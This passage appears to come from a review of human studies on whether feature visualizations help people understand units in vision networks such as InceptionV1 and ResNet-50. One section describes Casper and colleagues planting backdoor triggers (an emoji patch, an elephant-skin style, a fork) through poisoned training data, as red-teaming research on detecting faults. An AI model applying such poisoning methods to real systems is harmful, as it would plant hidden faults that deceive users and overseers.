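Olah's main argument for optimizing an input is that it separates what causes a response from what occurs alongside the cause. A person who has learned the cause should be able to predict how the response changes when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and, in each, covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with its average colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more.

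The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned each to one of five groups. Four groups saw reference images: nine optimized images, nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most. A control group saw no references. The researchers also calculated how well a few simple rules would do without any knowledge of the unit.

| Basis for the choice | Correct answers |
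|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred images | 66 to 67% |
| No reference images | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides the plainer region | 63% |

The abstract gives 68 per cent for optimized images, but the difference doesn't matter here. All four kinds of reference helped about equally, and only the control group did significantly worse. The two lead researchers took the test and scored 1 to 6 per cent higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. People scored well above chance without references because the photographs that activate a unit most strongly often do so through something prominent, which they can guess.

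These results don't support the claim that optimized images teach people more about causes than photographs do, but they don't refute it either, because the square had a fixed size and shape. A square large enough to cover a dog's eye may also cover much of its face, so the test is too coarse to show whether people had learned that the unit responds to the eye alone. People did well on one unit that seemed to detect a yellow and black pattern, but they scored only a little above chance on most units.

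### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 has 6.8 million weights, which is small by later standards. There was reason to expect larger networks and training sets to make units easier to interpret, because a network with more units has less need to pack several features into each one, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with up to 89 million weights, trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. The study used the two-image test on 767 randomly chosen units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

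With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people scored slightly lower on the most recent designs. Optimized images helped less than photographs in every network tested with them. Because the method's settings had been chosen for InceptionV1, the researchers adjusted them for each network until the images excited the units to a comparable degree. They made no optimized images for the vision transformers because they did not trust the available method.

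Optimized images were most helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. They helped people significantly more than the ordinary ResNet-50's optimized images did, but less than photographs did.

All of these scores come from the easiest version of the test, which pairs one of the photographs that excite the unit most with one of those that excite it least. This version can't distinguish a unit that is silent for 90 per cent of its inputs from one whose response rises steadily, if both have the same best and worst input. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with less extreme pairs on two networks. They kept the same reference images but drew the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then from the 95th and the 85th.

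With photographs as references, scores dropped sharply at the first step and kept falling. With optimized images, scores fell close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not test harder pairs with these images because scores had been fairly low even in the easiest version. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 others, so optimized images gave people almost no help in judging photographs only slightly below the top. This fits the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that InceptionV1 processes optimized images differently from photographs in most of its layers.

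The less extreme photographs may excite the unit for some other reason, in which case the reference images could not have helped. The researchers looked for separate clusters of strong activations and found a single distribution that tapered off smoothly. This makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since a polysemantic unit can respond to cats and cars with overlapping strengths.

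#### Right answers without useful images

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the test. They replaced the strongly exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, and left the weakly exciting ones in place. People could now learn almost nothing from the references about what excited the unit, but they still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could apparently work out what did not excite the unit and choose the other photograph.

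In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but the transformer was further above its own baseline (about 26 points, against 23 for ResNet-50).

Knowing what fails to excite a unit is still knowledge about the unit, though, so an answer reached by elimination is not always empty.

### A program in place of the judges

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the judges with a program that compares pictures. It uses DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. For a new photograph $q$, let $s_+(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly exciting references and $s_-(q)$ its average similarity to the weakly exciting ones.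 The program's probability of choosing correctly between $q_1$, the photograph that excites the unit more, and $q_2$ is

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(\alpha\,\bigl[(s_+(q_1) - s_-(q_1)) - (s_+(q_2) - s_-(q_2))\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity counts. Suppose $q_1$ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and $q_2$ has 0.4 to both. The bracket is then 0.3, so the program favours $q_1$. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

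Across the units from the 2023 study, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, and noise in the human scores limits any such correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also tested the program's predictions on units that people had not yet judged. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest, and tested them with 236 new participants. People found the first group easier than randomly chosen units and the second group harder.

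The program has no information about the unit except the pictures. Its success suggests that people, too, solve the test largely by matching pictures that look alike. It also compares each photograph with the weakly exciting references, so it can rule out photographs that resemble them, as Colin and colleagues found people do.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. The survey used photographs as references, so it measures how visually consistent a unit's most activating photographs are and provides little evidence about optimized images.

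### Triggers planted in a network

A person can score perfectly on the two-image test for a unit that the network ignores. If all of a unit's outgoing weights were zero, removing it would not change the network's output, but the photographs that activate it most strongly might still all show dogs. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) started from the network's behaviour instead, planting faults in a ResNet-50 and testing whether synthesized images helped people find them.

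They planted 12 faults, with three kinds of trigger, by adding a few doctored examples of each to the training data, about one in every 3,000 images for most of them. Each fault made the network give a particular wrong answer in response to a particular trigger. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
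|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into a photograph | A smiley emoji makes it a "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant-skin texture makes it "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| Object that occurs in the photograph | A fork makes it a "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

Someone who has only ordinary photographs will not see the emoji or the elephant-skin style among a unit's strongest examples, because none of the photographs contains either. A careful search of the collection might have exposed the third kind of trigger, however, because Casper and colleagues planted those triggers by relabelling training photographs that already contained a fork or an apple.

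The study compared nine ways of synthesizing images. Four were forms of activation maximization, which produced the image with either the Fourier method or a small network that draws the picture, and maximized either the output unit for the wrong category or units in the layer before it. Most of the others looked for a patch that makes the network choose the wrong category when pasted into a photograph. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images for every trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

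No method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. The Fourier images, the kind that Borowski's participants had seen, were among the worst and showed no convincing sign of success. Activation maximization with the drawing network did much better and was among the best four methods when applied to the output unit. The other three searched for patches, and one of them showed people the natural images that most resembled its synthetic patches instead of the patches themselves. None of the methods revealed the style triggers.

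Images of units one layer earlier helped less than images of the output unit, even though the researchers had chosen the ten units that most raised the wrong category's score. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that several of the ten images showed features that had little to do with the trigger. This is direct evidence that someone can examine a network's most relevant units one at a time and still miss what they do together.

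People did slightly, but not significantly, better with the images from all nine methods together than with those from any one method. The test was easier than a real search for faults because participants had a list of eight candidates and because networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. It included only 12 triggers, so the ranking of the methods could easily change with another set.

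### Newer images and different questions

VITAL optimizes an image to match the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing one activation. Görgün and colleagues tested it with 58 people, who did three tasks. In the first, they rated from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted the name of a category. In the second, they rated how well an image for a unit in a middle layer fitted the photograph patches that excite that unit most. In the third, they described an image in their own words, and a program measured how close the description was to the category's name.

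VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the third, which gives people no hint, its median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. All but the worst 5 per cent of its descriptions scored about 0.5 or higher, compared with about 0.25 or higher for the other methods.

These tasks measure whether people recognize the image, not whether they can predict what the unit will do. The second task also favours VITAL because the raters compared its image with the same kind of photograph patches that the method had tried to match. A fairer comparison would use VITAL's images in the two-image test with photographs from the 99th percentile, where the older optimized images failed.

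Colin and colleagues, who had criticised the two-image test, replaced it with two tests that offer no wrong option to eliminate. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The researchers applied both tests to sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three features that contributed most to its classification. A good score therefore applies to features that affect the model's output, which the two-image test does not ensure.

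On the clicking test, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer trained on labelled photographs had a median score of 86. Four general-purpose networks of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Features that were active in a small region of the image were easier for people to locate and describe, but this finding rests on rough correlations across only six networks. People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network on which they scored lowest in the clicking test and agreed least in their descriptions.

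For every feature, participants saw an optimized image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excited the feature, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. The scores therefore reflect the combined effect of all three. Repeating the clicking test without the optimized image would show how much that image contributed.
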